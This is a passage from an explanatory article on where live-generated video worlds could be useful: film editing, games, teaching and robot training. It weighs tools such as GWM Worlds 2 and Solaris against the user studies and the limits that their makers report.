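Live generation could help filmmakers by letting them correct a scene as it appears. Krea's users can change the prompt while frames are arriving. *StreamStudio* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an editing tool built at Adobe that also lets a director return to an earlier moment and try again from there. The software has to recover the model's KV cache from that moment as well as the picture, because otherwise the new take wouldn't continue properly from the old one.

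A finished film may still turn out better if it isn't generated live. Runway found that GWM Worlds 2 made better video when the user wrote all the instructions in advance, because they could describe much more of each scene. If the camera turns around in live play, the model has to invent whatever comes into view. Live generation therefore seems most useful for trying out ideas.

In games, generated worlds could respond to actions that no programmer planned for. GWM Worlds 2 lets several people control different characters in the same world, or lets one of them control the weather and lighting. The multiplayer model in the table was also built for play, and one B200 can run it at 20 frames per second.

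Players seem to value a quick response. In the camera-steering study by Chou and colleagues, 49 percent of responses rated the faster version more suitable for uses such as gaming, and 22 percent chose the slower one. ABot-World-0 shows that a home computer can generate a world, but a delay of 1.2 seconds would make most action games unplayable.

GWM Worlds 2 has other problems as a game engine. Fast camera turns damage the picture, and the model's long-term memory is imperfect. A game also has to keep track of facts such as a player's health or who has the key, and Runway writes that this can require separate software. A conventional game engine tracks such facts reliably and doesn't need a data-centre GPU for every session.

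### Teaching and robot training

Runway argues that a generated tutor can react to a confused student and repeat an explanation at any hour, in any language. Employees could also practise difficult conversations, such as one with an angry customer. Solaris can turn a chemistry lesson into a scene where students hold a flame to different materials.

Runway calls such a tutor "categorically more effective than a static lesson" but cites no study of learning. The Solaris paper includes a user study with 250 participants and nearly 7,500 comparisons. Participants preferred Solaris to an interface coded by the language model Claude Opus 5 in 62 percent of comparisons on following instructions and 72 percent on behaving naturally. This is good evidence that people liked how Solaris responded, but the study didn't measure whether they learned anything or whether the chemistry was correct.

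Alaluf and colleagues recognise that in teaching, a convincing wrong answer is worse than no answer. They also report that the model has trouble keeping text stable and readable, which is a serious weakness for lessons full of labels and formulas. For now, it is probably best suited to conversation practice, where a small visual error matters less.

Robot developers could test control software in generated worlds, which is what the robotics version of GWM-1 is for. Runway tried a simple version of this with GWM Worlds 2. An AI agent successfully steered a generated robot to a red flag, to a blue one, and then to both in order. But the robot could move in only four directions, and the test didn't involve a real robot. If friction or weight is wrong in the generated world, a robot could learn habits there that fail in the real world.

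Training also depends less on live speed than the other uses do, because control software can wait for the next frame if the simulation pauses with it, while a human player notices every pause. Robot developers would gain more from accurate physics and cheap video than from a first frame in under 100 milliseconds.
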